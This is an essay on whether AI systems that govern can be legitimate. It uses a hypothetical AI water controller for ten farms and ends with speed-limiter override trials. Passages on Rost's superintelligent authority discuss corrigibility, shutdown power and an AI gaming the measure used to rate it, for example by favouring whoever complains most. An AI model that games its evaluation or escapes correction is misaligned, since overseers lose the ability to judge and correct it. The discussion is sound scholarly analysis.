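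An argument by David Estlund could support the authority of an AI controller that rations water among ten farms. Agreeing to become a slave has no moral effect because it would be wrong to agree. Estlund suggests that refusing also has no effect when it would be wrong to refuse. If the orchards downstream will die unless all ten farms accept rationing, a farmer who refuses may still have a duty to comply. Critics ask whether the danger to the orchards creates this duty by itself, in which case consent is irrelevant. The argument also depends on the farmer having a duty to accept this particular controller, even though accepting a ration from an elected steward could save the orchards just as well.

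### If most governments fail too

If authority requires actual consent, most governments lack authority. Philosophical anarchists accept this conclusion. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues in *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (2005) that actual consent is the right basis for both political obligation and state legitimacy. He has also concluded that the other arguments for a duty to obey the law fail, so only the few people who have expressly committed themselves, for instance by an oath of citizenship, have anything like a general duty to obey it.

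Robert Paul Wolff's more sweeping argument starts from the claim that each person's primary obligation is to be autonomous, which means refusing to be ruled. On this view, nobody can accept another's authority and stay autonomous, except in a direct democracy where every citizen approves every law. Simmons thinks the argument fails, partly because it would also seem to rule out promises and contracts.

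These views are less radical in practice than they sound. Murder would still be wrong without a law against it, and Simmons doesn't think people must oppose a state merely because it is illegitimate. Michael Huemer would prefer to have no state, but regards philosophical anarchism as a second-best view that could be a step towards that.

On Simmons's account, neither an AI nor a human ruler has authority over people who haven't consented. A government that lacks authority can't pass any on to its software, so official approval wouldn't give a system authority. But a new system for a small group could have a better claim to authority than an existing state, because ten farmers could all sign a contract, whereas no government has obtained the free agreement of everyone born in its territory. Wolff's exception gives less support to the controller's authority, because even if all ten farmers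 approved its installation, they would be following rations they hadn't individually approved.

Chung and Schiff assessed the governance of AI by the standards of Thomas Hobbes, Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. They found it deficient by all five, with gaps in areas including accountability, participation and the protection of rights. Much government by human officials would also fail some of those standards, so the result counts against AI in particular only where the officials it replaces would have done better.

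Many philosophers think the anarchists' conclusion shows that consent was the wrong requirement. John Horton, for example, doubts that political life could continue more or less unchanged if people gave up the idea of political obligation. Philosophers who reject the consent requirement need another source for the duty to obey.

### Taking a fair share of the burden

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a basis for obligation that doesn't depend on consent. He argued that when people restrict themselves under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. Suppose nine farms agree on water rations and keep to them, and as a result water reaches a tenth farm in August for the first time. The tenth farmer never joined the agreement, but by Hart's principle would have to accept a ration too.

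The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes Robert Nozick's objection, which uses the example of a neighbourhood with a public address system. The neighbours assign each adult a day to play records, read news and tell stories over it. Someone who never agreed to this has enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days when their own turn comes. Nozick thinks they have no duty to take it, because people can't create obligations for others simply by giving them benefits.

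Defenders of fair play reply that amusing broadcasts are too trivial to create a duty. George Klosko requires that the benefits be worth the burden on recipients, that people can be presumed to want them, and that the scheme share benefits and burdens fairly. Water in August could well qualify. Simmons objects that receiving a benefit creates no duty unless the person accepts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* illustrates acceptance with a dissenter who goes out of their way to fetch water from a public well.

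The canal is an intermediate case between the broadcasts and the well. The tenth farmer opens the gate deliberately, but was entitled to draw from the canal before the scheme began and can't separate the old water from the new. Simmons accepts that people can incur a duty if they think a benefit is worth the burden and know that it comes from other people's cooperation. Neighbours who can see one another's gates are more likely to meet that condition than citizens who think of public services as something they buy with their taxes.

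Even if the tenth farmer has such a duty, the farmer owes it to the other nine, not to the controller or its vendor. The duty also depends on the scheme being cooperative, and a controller that the water agency imposes and bills for each month looks more like a purchase. And although the farmers benefit from the controller, they might have benefited more from some other arrangement.

### An equal say

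Farmers who lose a vote haven't consented to the result in any ordinary sense. Democratic theorists argue that they still have a reason to comply, because the vote counted everyone equally. Thomas Christiano observes that people need common rules but disagree about what justice requires, partly because they come from different backgrounds and tend to overrate their own interests. He concludes that someone who overrides a fair vote puts their own judgement above everyone else's. Niko Kolodny, who is concerned with social hierarchy, argues that if each person has the same influence over a decision, nobody is subordinate to anyone else in making it. Daniel Viehoff compares citizens to friends, who shouldn't let one friend's greater power settle what they do together.

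These arguments might favour machines, as Sparks and Jayaram (2022) contend in *Rule by Automation*. They draw on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. A kind master's slave is unfree because the master could stop being kind. Sparks and Jayaram think a police officer with wide discretion over whom to search has some of this capacity too, even under a democratic law. They argue that a machine can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. They also note that Kolodny writes favourably of inherited laws because dead legislators are nobody's social superiors, and they think the same is true of machines.

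One objection is that the machine carries out the will of whoever controls it. Sparks and Jayaram agree that a bank's lending software may encode the bankers' interests. They think automation reduces domination if the people's representatives adopt the system, those affected can contest its decisions, and it relies only on factors that everyone can accept. If a vendor can rewrite the canal formula overnight, the farmers depend on the vendor's goodwill. As long as the formula treats similar farms alike, each farmer can plan around it, but the vendor could still dominate them.

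Sparks and Jayaram made an exception for advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote in 2022. Such AI is less remote now. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that plan, adapt and pursue goals through a series of actions. Whether this amounts to a will is disputed, but an agent that could shut a valve in pursuit of its own goals would be much harder to exempt from Pettit's definition.

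Even if the controller has no will and no owner, it doesn't follow that it has authority. A drought doesn't subordinate anyone to another person either, but nobody has a duty to obey it.

A machine that takes away people's equal say does not necessarily destroy authority either. Kolodny distinguishes procedures that give everyone equal positive influence, such as votes, from those that are merely equal, such as lotteries, where influence is equal because nobody has any. A controller that nobody controls would be merely equal. It might do as well as a vote if voting matters only because it prevents hierarchy, but the farmers have lost something if voting also matters because, as Lazar thinks, a community should shape its own shared life. Lazar's view helps explain why a lottery seems reasonable for choosing conscripts but not for choosing laws, although Kolodny could answer that a lottery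 would simply produce worse laws.

Much therefore depends on whether the farmers vote for the formula themselves or leave the controller to make the choice that divides them most, between orchards and hay.

Sparks and Jayaram see a further problem even in a well-designed system. People can resent an unfair official, and the official may be moved by their resentment. They can criticise a machine but can't sensibly resent it, and its designers may be too distant from the decision to feel the blame. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether a democratic community needs this kind of exchange, though it would matter more in deciding a prison sentence than in deciding when to run a pump.

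### What a legislature can hand over

Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation is the most promising way to legitimate automated systems. They also consider public reason, the idea that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject, but find it too general to settle details such as how many errors to tolerate. One problem with democratic authorisation is that most voters and representatives can't judge technical questions. Stone and Mittelstadt answer with the example of insurance. A legislature authorises companies to sell it, sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, but leaves experts to calculate each premium.

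A central bank is a harder comparison, because its decisions affect everybody. Higher interest rates, for example, help savers and hurt borrowers. Elected governments commonly defend giving the bank this power by saying that the law fixes its purpose, public officials appoint and question its governors, and the legislature can change the law. Most of this could also apply to an AI system, since a legislature could give it a target, require reports and keep the power to switch it off.

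A legislature couldn't question a machine as it questions a central bank governor, who has to answer for a decision and may lose the job over it. Engin and colleagues hold that accountability is part of what governing is, so some decisions, which they call the "non-delegable core", need an answerable human however good the machine's output is. On this view, a machine could recommend interest rates to a governor who takes responsibility for them, but not replace the governor. The requirement would achieve little if the governor couldn't judge the recommendation.

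How precisely the AI's purpose is defined also matters. An inflation target gives a central bank a number to aim at, while "share the water fairly" leaves open most of what the farmers disagree about. Locke held that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people entrusted that power to it alone. Giving a machine such a vague instruction comes close to such a transfer. A private supplier adds another difficulty. When the British government tried out GOV.UK Chat, which used ChatGPT to answer questions about public services, Stone and Mittelstadt worried that OpenAI would gain power over how citizens deal with the state.

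Mei and Broyde want authorisation to come from local bodies as well as national ones, so that a tribal government or a tenants' council could refuse an algorithmic tool in its own domain. This would let the farmers' association reject a controller that the water agency chose. The arrangement would work less well if an association upstream used the same right to refuse all limits on its water use.

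Real elections also do not give everyone equal influence. If two rich farms paid for the campaign that won the vote, the other eight would have reason to doubt the result. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote can still confer some legitimacy, though one that is too unequal confers none.

### Votes that nobody can take back

Suppose six of the ten farmers vote to install the controller with no means of removing it. Locke argued that parents can't bind their children by any agreement, since grown children are as free as their parents were. But this principle gives the farmers' children only limited protection, because Locke also let parents attach conditions to the land they leave. A daughter who inherits the sixth farm might have to accept the controller or give up the farm.

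A better objection is that the six would deny others an equal say, because they would be deciding every future ration for people who will never get a vote on it. Kolodny thinks citizens must be able to choose their representatives and contest what they do, which requires regular elections. Living people can normally repeal even the inherited laws that Kolodny favours.

A community's vote to build a dam may still be legitimate even if the dam will permanently flood a valley. But that vote decides one question, while a permanent controller would also decide questions that nobody has thought of yet, such as what to do if half the farms change crops.

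A controller can also become hard to remove without anyone voting for that. If the farms scrap their hand-operated gates and the steward who knew how to share the water retires, the farms could lose a year's harvest by switching the controller off. The association could guard against this by giving the controller a three-year term that ends unless a new vote renews it, and by keeping the old gates in working order.

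## Whether people must be able to understand and challenge the decisions

If the farmers vote every three years on whether to keep the controller, they need to know something about how it has rationed their water. Suppose it shuts the sixth farm's valve at noon and the farmer asks why. One answer would describe how the model works, such as which numbers it multiplied to forecast demand. Another would state the rule it applied, perhaps that a farm that has used 80 per cent of its weekly ration must stop drawing until evening. A third would give the reason for the rule, which might be that the farms at the bottom of the canal otherwise get no water in the afternoon. Philosophers who say that people must be able to understand the decisions that govern them don't all mean the same kind of answer.

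### Workings, rules and reasons

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that rulers must therefore be able to justify what they do by "public reason", in terms accessible to every citizen. Reuben Binns applies this idea to software in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), arguing that we can't expect people to abide by an algorithm's outputs if they could reasonably reject its standards of evidence or its values.

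Public reason mainly demands the reason for having the rule. If the vendor favoured orchards because its founder thought fruit-growing holier than haymaking, a hay farmer could reasonably reject the formula. The fact that trees take years to replace is at least a reason that every farmer can assess. But a good justification for a rule doesn't show that the controller follows it. Rawls asked only that the state's coercive acts be justifiable, as Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, and Lazar thinks people are owed more than that. The argument has four steps:

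1. Those who use high-stakes power to govern must follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern, unless some extremely valuable goal requires otherwise.
2. They meet these conditions only if the people who authorise them can find out whether they do. This is the publicity requirement.
3. People can find out only if those in power can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.
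4. So anyone who governs through a computer system owes the political community explanations.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Lazar's case for it begins with procedures, since nobody can hold rulers to a rule without knowing whether they keep it. Lazar then argues that authorisation, like consent, has to be informed, that other people have to know about it, and that there has to be a way to check that nobody has withdrawn it.

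Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, tells only those chosen, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Lazar thinks the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority. This seems right, because authority consists in giving people a reason to obey, and the passer-by has no more reason to obey a real constable than an impostor who tells the same story. One could object that the constables have authority and merely can't prove it, as an heir may own a house even though the will is lost, but owning a house doesn't consist in giving strangers a reason to obey.

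Rulers must be able to explain their system to a reasonably competent citizen who asks, but they need not explain every decision to everyone or explain a model's billions of parameters. Lazar wants people to be able to find out which rule the system applied, what data its designers used, and whether changing an irrelevant fact, such as a person's race, would have changed the result. They should also be able to trace each choice to a person and that person's authority back to the voters.

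Lazar also wants explanations to show how easily a decision could have gone the other way. Suppose the vendor trained two controllers that were each right 85% of the time, but one made most of its mistakes on the tenth farm. If an engineer picked that one by tossing a coin, the tenth farmer has a complaint that no one could detect from the overall score.

When a system has learned from data, its rules are hard to separate from its workings. If the controller learned its policy from data on past harvests, nobody wrote a rule, and a summary such as "it favours farms that went short last week" may be only roughly true. To provide the rule Lazar asks for, people may then have to research how the model works or choose a simpler one.

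Some systems also become less effective if people know how they work. A farmer who knew which sensor triggered a cut could water the ground around it. Lazar answers that the explanation is owed to the community, so officials can give it privately to elected representatives, much as a military should explain its use of AI to representatives without revealing it to the enemy.

Another objection is that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Engel considers the human brain at least as opaque as a language model, but notes that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with one another. Lazar replies that a public office can show what evidence it used, what reasons it gave and who signed the decision, without anyone needing to know how the official's brain works. An agency that uses software could keep the same records.

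### Danaher's argument and Volkov's reply

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes the best-known argument that opaque algorithms undermine legitimate government. "Algocracy" is his term for governance organised by algorithms that structure and limit what people can do. He separates the worry that such systems collect data secretly from the worry that people can't understand them, and bases his argument on the second. He argues that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both.

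Danaher bases the first premise on citizens' moral equality. He argues that a general rationale isn't enough. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not every detail. He supports the second premise by pointing to trade secrets, machine learning systems that generate their own rules, and programs built on top of one another until nobody can follow the whole. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but couldn't find a particular item without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually become like this, as officials adopt each system because it works well.

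Requiring a person to review each decision may not help. The reviewer may be unable to interpret the system, and if only experts can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them. People already depend on experts in much of public life, but Danaher regards that as a compromise to improve on. He also considers giving each citizen an AI assistant to interpret official systems. Such assistants are now common, and Maurer and Vériter expect that digital technology can strengthen people's ability to scrutinise government (*Relational Legitimacy in the Age of Algorithmic Governance*). But Danaher's objections to relying on assistants still have some force, because governments and companies hold most of the data and someone other than the citizen builds the assistant.

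The argument doesn't show that every opaque system is illegitimate. Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and that algorithms might catch more tax evaders or reduce officials' bias. He therefore thinks we should weigh the loss of understanding against such gains, and doubts that people should simply resist these systems.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher's argument oversimplifies because opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of obligations to the public and of the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense, so the standards for human governments apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that the illegitimacy of rule by algorithms needs a different basis, not that such rule is legitimate.

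The claim that opacity harms people indirectly, by violating other rights they have, is plausible. Nobody can explain why a lottery drum released one ball rather than another, but this wrongs no one, because the entrants had no right to a reasoned choice. A secret method of judging guilt, however, would violate a defendant's right to answer the evidence.

However, the reply doesn't excuse officials who deploy an opaque system. They must still give reasons, hear appeals and stay within the law. If the software leaves them unable to do so, they violate people's rights, and on Volkov's own account the opacity then undermines legitimacy. *The contractual vacuum* (2026) describes how this happens when a public body buys AI. The body remains formally responsible, but the facts a court would need to review are held elsewhere. The paper cites a ruling by a court in The Hague that a Dutch system for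 detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because its interference with that right wasn't transparent and foreseeable enough.

An authority can block a challenge by withholding the code behind a decision. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* reports that an automated system in Sweden misallocated school places for thousands of students. The local government refused to share the code, arguing that the plaintiffs could not prove they needed it, but they could not prove this without seeing the code. Officials had a duty to answer the families even though an algorithm had allocated the places.

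Volkov's reply is stronger when no official controls the system. Even then, whoever handed over the power had duties to the people affected. Those people would also be ruled by a system that owed them nothing, and anyone who thinks rulers must answer to the people they rule will see that as an objection to the system itself.

### Who dominates when software decides

The farmers may have a complaint even if nobody has violated their rights, because on Pettit's theory someone else's uncontrolled capacity to interfere is enough to make them unfree. Suppose the director of the water agency can change any ration at will, but likes the farmers and has always given them their fair share. They still avoid criticising the director at meetings, because their water depends on the director's goodwill. Pettit would say that the director dominates them, even if they were too trusting to worry about losing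 their water.

Ending the domination requires control by the farmers, not just better behaviour by the director. An appeal panel that could reverse any change would help even if it never had to reverse one. Pettit holds that state coercion avoids domination only when citizens share equally in controlling those in power. Rost observes that people can exercise this control only if they can tell when an interference is arbitrary. So the farmers have to understand enough about a ration to know when to appeal.

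Lazar doesn't accept Pettit's conception of liberty, because he thinks that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and that the ideal combines several concerns that are clearer when considered separately. If the director would wrong a farmer only once in a thousand years, the threat to liberty as Lazar understands it is tiny. But the director still stands above the farmers and decides matters that belong to the community, so Lazar would object to the arrangement too.

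If the director installs the controller, the official, the software's owner and the machine might each dominate the people affected. An official who can override a ration without challenge clearly has the capacity that Pettit describes, and so does an owner who can change the software. Lazar notes that Northpointe's chief executive can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling engineers to build a different understanding of fairness into COMPAS. The official and the owner can therefore both dominate the same defendant.

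Automation can also strengthen whoever is in charge. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials' capacity to resist from within. If the director told ten gatekeepers to cut off a farmer for speaking to a newspaper, some might refuse or tell the newspaper, whereas ordinary software would shut the valve. Sparks and Jayaram were right that automation can remove a junior official's discretion, but that discretion can also obstruct a senior official's abuse of power.

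The machine itself can plausibly dominate people only if it has something like a will of its own, which ordinary software lacks. A language model is a harder case because its training gives it tendencies that its users didn't choose and may not be able to change.

### Moral positions that users did not choose

Such tendencies can differ between models. In a trolley experiment that Engel ran with two colleagues, Claude usually refused to push someone off the bridge or sacrifice a patient, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral usually agreed.

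The researchers tried to shift these answers by giving the models three different instructions. The first was to reason deontologically, treating some acts as wrong even if they produce better results. The second was to reason as utilitarians, judging an act by how much good it does overall, and the third was to balance the two approaches. Only Gemini readily adapted its answers to the instructions.

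These models probably learned from similar text. Engel attributes the differences to what companies do with that text, including feedback from human raters, artificial training data and restrictions on harmful use. Companies keep much of this secret. Lazar sees Anthropic's publication of Claude's constitution as a step forward, but it is still unclear how Claude applies it.

Engel's experiment also shows that outsiders can discover some of a model's moral positions without access to its workings. The farmers could give a prospective controller 50 invented disputes between orchard and hay growers, tell it which values to apply, and see whether its answers changed. Answers to imaginary cases may not predict how the model would operate real valves, but if the instructions made little difference, as with Llama, the farmers would at least know to choose another model.

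### A ruler whose reasoning nobody can follow

In the cases discussed so far, the people affected could in principle understand the system, given enough disclosure and research. Rost asks what would happen if they couldn't. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Rawls assumes that citizens can follow a justification, Pettit that they can recognise arbitrary interference, and Raz that they can assess whether an authority has served them well.

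Rost tests this assumption on an imagined superintelligent system that is far better than any human institution at most of the work of government. Its powers are limited to a specified domain, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must reauthorise it periodically. The system at least tries to do its job. Rost evaluates it on six dimensions and treats each as necessary.

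| Dimension | What it requires | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for rightful rule | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, an obligation to justify decisions, and effective sanctions | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Human power to correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remove |
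| Non-domination | Effective means for people to contest and control it | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power only over matters that lower levels of government can't handle | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | A wider system of government that keeps working if it fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |

The four structural failures would occur however engineers built the system. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity, which better research tools might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Only incomprehensibility makes public reason impossible. Rost adds that Jürgen Habermas requires law to come from deliberation among free and equal citizens, and the machine doesn't take part in that deliberation. Non-domination fails because the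 machine's power comes from the gap in ability. Replacing officials or rewriting a mandate doesn't close that gap, and a legal right to override the machine does little to help people who can't use it effectively.

Subsidiarity fails because a system that does everything better will tend to take on more tasks. Legislatures may hand it new subjects one at a time, a crisis may push it past its limits, or its own subject may turn out to be inseparable from others. Resilience fails because one central system is a single point of failure. These are the two failures that Rost thinks institutional design could fix. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several systems could check one another instead of one governing alone.

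Rost also argues that safeguards would no longer compensate for one another's failures. Legislators can hold even a secretive central bank to account because, with help from economists, they can judge its performance for themselves. If they couldn't evaluate a machine's performance, they would have trouble understanding its reasons, questioning it and knowing when to punish it.

A critic could say that Rost guaranteed the result by applying democratic standards to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions fare differently under the framework, with central banks doing well on accountability and the European Commission less well on non-domination. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that its standards are right for a machine. Rost accepts that a more permissive framework might exist, but it would need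 another basis for legitimacy and another safeguard against domination.

Finding an answer and justifying it are often different tasks, which leaves a gap in Rost's argument that a machine confined to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage. It might take a machine to find a rota that satisfies 200 demands from ten farms, but the farmers could check it line by line. Rost's problem remains for decisions that nobody can check this way, such as emptying the reservoir in May because of a 30-year forecast of rainfall and politics.

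### Whether good results could replace reasons

People who can't check the reasoning behind a decision might judge it by its results instead. Most patients would choose a more effective drug over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar accepts this, but thinks medicine has three features that government by software often lacks: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome.

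Detention before trial shows how hard such testing can be. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. Lazar says that randomised trials are inconceivable here. Researchers can still compare similar defendants who came before stricter and more lenient judges, but this yields error rates for groups and doesn't show whether the program was right about one person. A trial would be easier on the canal, because the farmers could leave a few valves open at random on days when the controller called for them to be shut, and measure the water downstream.

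Raz's theory seems well suited to this approach, since people can judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning. Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for a superintelligent system, but sees two difficulties. The system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may influence the measures people use to judge it. If the farmers rated their controller by the number of complaints, it could score well by giving extra water to whoever complained most. They could choose a better measure, but in Rost's extreme case only the system would understand whether the measure captured what people cared about.

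Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes. Even there, they need a way to report failures. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that people who don't understand how an algorithm works can't meaningfully contest its decisions, and that without their reports of failure, or "fire alarms," the system loses feedback it needs for correction. The tenth farmer, whose losses an average can hide, would need some way to show that the ration caused them.

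Lazar's further objection would apply even if every result were good. Someone who follows a horoscope in every decision might do well by luck, but Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that the same is true of communities. The example is persuasive partly because the person succeeds by luck. Farmers who had tested a controller for three years would have good reason to follow it on when to run the pumps, even without knowing how it reached each answer. But no such test could settle the choice between orchards and hay. If the controller made that choice for them, they would need to know its reasons to accept or reject them, and each farmer who lost water would need someone with the power to hear an appeal.

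## Restraints that leave no way to disobey

An appeal takes time. Suppose the sixth farm's barn catches fire an hour after the controller has shut the valve. If the ration were only a written rule, the farmer would open the gate, put out the fire and explain later. Because the valve won't open, the farmer has to find water somewhere else. Even if the ration was fair and whoever set it had every right to forbid the farmer to take more, they may not have had the right to make taking more impossible.

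### A rule, a fine and a valve

A farmer who wants more water than the ration allows can take it and put up with the neighbours' disapproval. A fine makes this more expensive, but the farmer still has a choice, and a panel can consider the circumstances before anyone pays. A locked valve removes the choice, so its operator needs a right to enforce the ration, not just a right to give directives.

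There is a simple argument that the right to forbid an act does include the right to prevent it. If the farmer has no right to the extra water, the valve takes nothing that belonged to the farmer. In the same way, locking a front door does not wrong a burglar, who had no right to enter.

The argument works only if the restraint blocks exactly what the rule forbids. Most rules have exceptions, and many legal systems excuse someone who breaks a law to prevent a much greater harm. A farmer who takes extra water to save a burning barn probably does nothing wrong, but a valve that responds only to volume stays shut. The operator's right to stop people from taking water wrongfully doesn't obviously extend to cases like this.

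Whether an override reduces harm depends on how often people need it, how often they misuse it, and how much harm is at stake each time. Suppose farmers try to exceed their water rations 100 times, twice to fight a fire. Each extra draw does one unit of harm to the neighbours, and each unchecked fire does 100. A valve with no override then leads to 200 units of harm. If the valve has an override button and farmers misuse it in 20 of the other 98 cases, the misuse does only 20 units of harm. The override becomes the worse option if each misuse does more than 10 units of harm, as it might if the button were on a car's speed limiter and a driver used it to pass a school at 100 miles per hour.

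### Limits from outside and from within

Lazar's distinction between extrinsic and intermediary power helps explain what changes when software replaces a rule. Extrinsic power shapes people's dealings from the outside. A law, for instance, sets a boundary that people can cross if they are willing to risk the penalty. Intermediary power partly makes up the relationship itself, so it determines what people can do within it. Lazar writes that refusing this kind of power is "impossible unless it is intentionally designed in". In the Horizon virtual world, for example, Meta removed users' ability to enter another avatar's personal space, as well as forbidding them to grope one another's avatars.

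Lazar sees chatbots in a similar way. A company that trains a model not to explain how to build a bomb removes an option from the user, so "aligning" the model is partly a way of exercising power over its users. A valve or a speed limiter is a less clear example, because it doesn't connect people as a virtual world does. But it too lets people refuse only if a designer has given them a way to.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that computer code regulates behaviour, much as law does. Physical design can do the same. For example, a speed bump slows drivers who have never read the traffic laws. Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for designing products, places or processes so that people can't do certain things. This differs from a legal rule, which sets out what people ought to do.

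In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword asks whether the principles that Lon Fuller proposed for good law could also apply to such restraints. Fuller thought that laws should be public, reasonably stable and possible to obey. A locked valve meets the last requirement, because nobody can disobey it, but it can easily fail the other two. Farmers may discover the limit only when the water stops, and the operator could change it overnight. Governments have some reason to avoid this with laws because, as Lazar notes, laws work best when people comply willingly. Officials normally have to publicise a major change and introduce it gradually. The owner of a platform, however, does not need people's cooperation to change what billions of them can do.

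### Why courts have started to order speed limiters

Cars provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to such restraints. Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's position with a digital map of speed limits, then warns the driver or limits the engine. The European Union has required it in all new vehicles since July 2024. But ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024) explains that carmakers can meet the requirement with just an audible alert, which leaves the driver free to speed.

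Some American laws are stricter but apply only to drivers with bad records. *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026) reports that since 1 July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order limiters for people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pushed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 miles per hour on one street and 45 on another. Washington, D.C., Maryland and Washington State have passed similar laws. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, the Washington State law will apply from January 2029 and let drivers override the device three times a month.

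The main argument for these laws is that a fine does not help anyone the driver has already hit. New York City's trial on about 500 of its own vehicles suggests limiters can prevent a good deal of speeding. Vehicles with limiters spent 64 per cent less time travelling more than 11 miles per hour over the limit than a comparison group did.

A limiter can also replace a harsher punishment. Patrick Hope, who sponsored the Virginia law, sees the limiter as an alternative to jail or a suspended licence. Governing cites research suggesting that 75 per cent of people with suspended licences drive anyway. Most people in the United States need a car to get to work, so a driver whose speed is limited may lose less than one who can't legally drive.

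Limiters may also make enforcement more equal, because they apply the same limit to whoever is driving, while a police officer chooses which speeding driver to stop. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) adds that escalating fines are hardest on people with low incomes. But Fortune reports that a limiter costs $4 a day plus $100 for installation, or $1,560 for the first year, although low-income offenders would pay less.

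These laws largely avoid one problem with the canal controller. A court convicts the driver before anyone fits the device, so the driver has had a hearing, and the restraint responds to something the driver did. Fitting every new car with a limiter that has no override would restrain millions of people who had done nothing wrong. That would need a different justification, probably based on the harm that even normally careful drivers can do.

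### What drivers did with an override

Three European trials show how drivers use a limiter when they can escape it. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, studied 79 British drivers, who each drove a specially equipped car for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. Drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by pressing the accelerator hard. They sped much less while it was on, but across the whole group speeding returned to its earlier level in the final month. The people who most needed the limiter generally used it least. Younger drivers overrode it more than older ones, men more than women, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than those who hadn't.

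A French trial called LAVIA compared a speed warning, a limiter that drivers could switch off and a permanent limiter. About 100 people each drove an equipped car for eight weeks, mostly in 2005. They had two weeks to get used to the car, then two weeks with each system, in that order. Even the permanent limiter had a "kick-down", which suspended it when the driver pressed hard on the accelerator.

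The switchable limiter did slightly better than the permanent one. Lassarre and Romon, in *Carnet de route du LAVIA*, report that both reduced the time drivers spent above the limit by about four percentage points. When drivers were speeding, their average excess over the limit fell by 23 per cent with the switchable version and by 13 per cent with the permanent one. On average, drivers turned the switchable limiter off for only 6.8 per cent of the time, and nearly half hardly ever turned it off. They used the kick-down for 5.3 per cent of the time with the permanent limiter and 3.9 per cent with the switchable one.

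Practice may explain some of the difference, because the drivers seem to have had the permanent limiter last and their use of the kick-down increased over the weeks. The results therefore don't prove that people cooperate more when they are free to refuse, but they do suggest that a limiter can still be useful when drivers can switch it off. A separate analysis, *LAVIA*, estimated that serious and fatal injuries in the crashes it covered would fall by 6 to 16 per cent if every car had the switchable version.

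Those drivers were mostly ordinary motorists, whereas a Dutch trial tried to recruit the kind of people a court might sentence. *Snelheidsslot en snelheidsmonitor* (van der Pas, van Ingen and de Wildt, 2012) reports on 51 volunteers, 23 of whom counted as serious offenders based on their recorded speeds. Twenty-five had a "speed lock", which held the car to within 3 to 5 km/h of the limit. The other 26 had a "speed monitor", which beeped when they drove too fast and imposed a temporary lock if they persisted.

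In built-up areas, drivers with the lock covered 26.5 per cent of their distance at more than 5 km/h over the limit before it was turned on, 5.4 per cent while it was on, and about 25 per cent after it was turned off. For drivers with the monitor, the corresponding figures were 27.8, 9.1 and about 20 per cent. The lock reduced speeding more while it was on, but the monitor seems to have had a more lasting effect, at least on those roads.

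The Dutch device also had an emergency button that released the lock for between 15 and 90 seconds. The researchers logged each use and spoke to some of the drivers who pressed it most. They counted 725 uses, excluding those prompted by faults or incorrect speed limits. Fifteen drivers never pressed the button, while ten made 577 of the uses. Eight of those ten were serious offenders.

Drivers in all three trials had some way to escape the limiter, so the results can't show what a limiter without one would do. They do show that the people whose driving is most dangerous tend to use an override most, which is a drawback of providing one. That doesn't settle whether drivers should have one, because people may have good reasons to escape a restraint.

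### Emergencies

The French engineers found one such reason on a slip road with a 70 km/h limit that joined a main road with a 110 km/h limit. Drivers regularly used the kick-down to merge. No one was in danger until the traffic became heavy. It would have been hard to write an exception for every such junction in advance, but an override lets the driver deal with the problem immediately.

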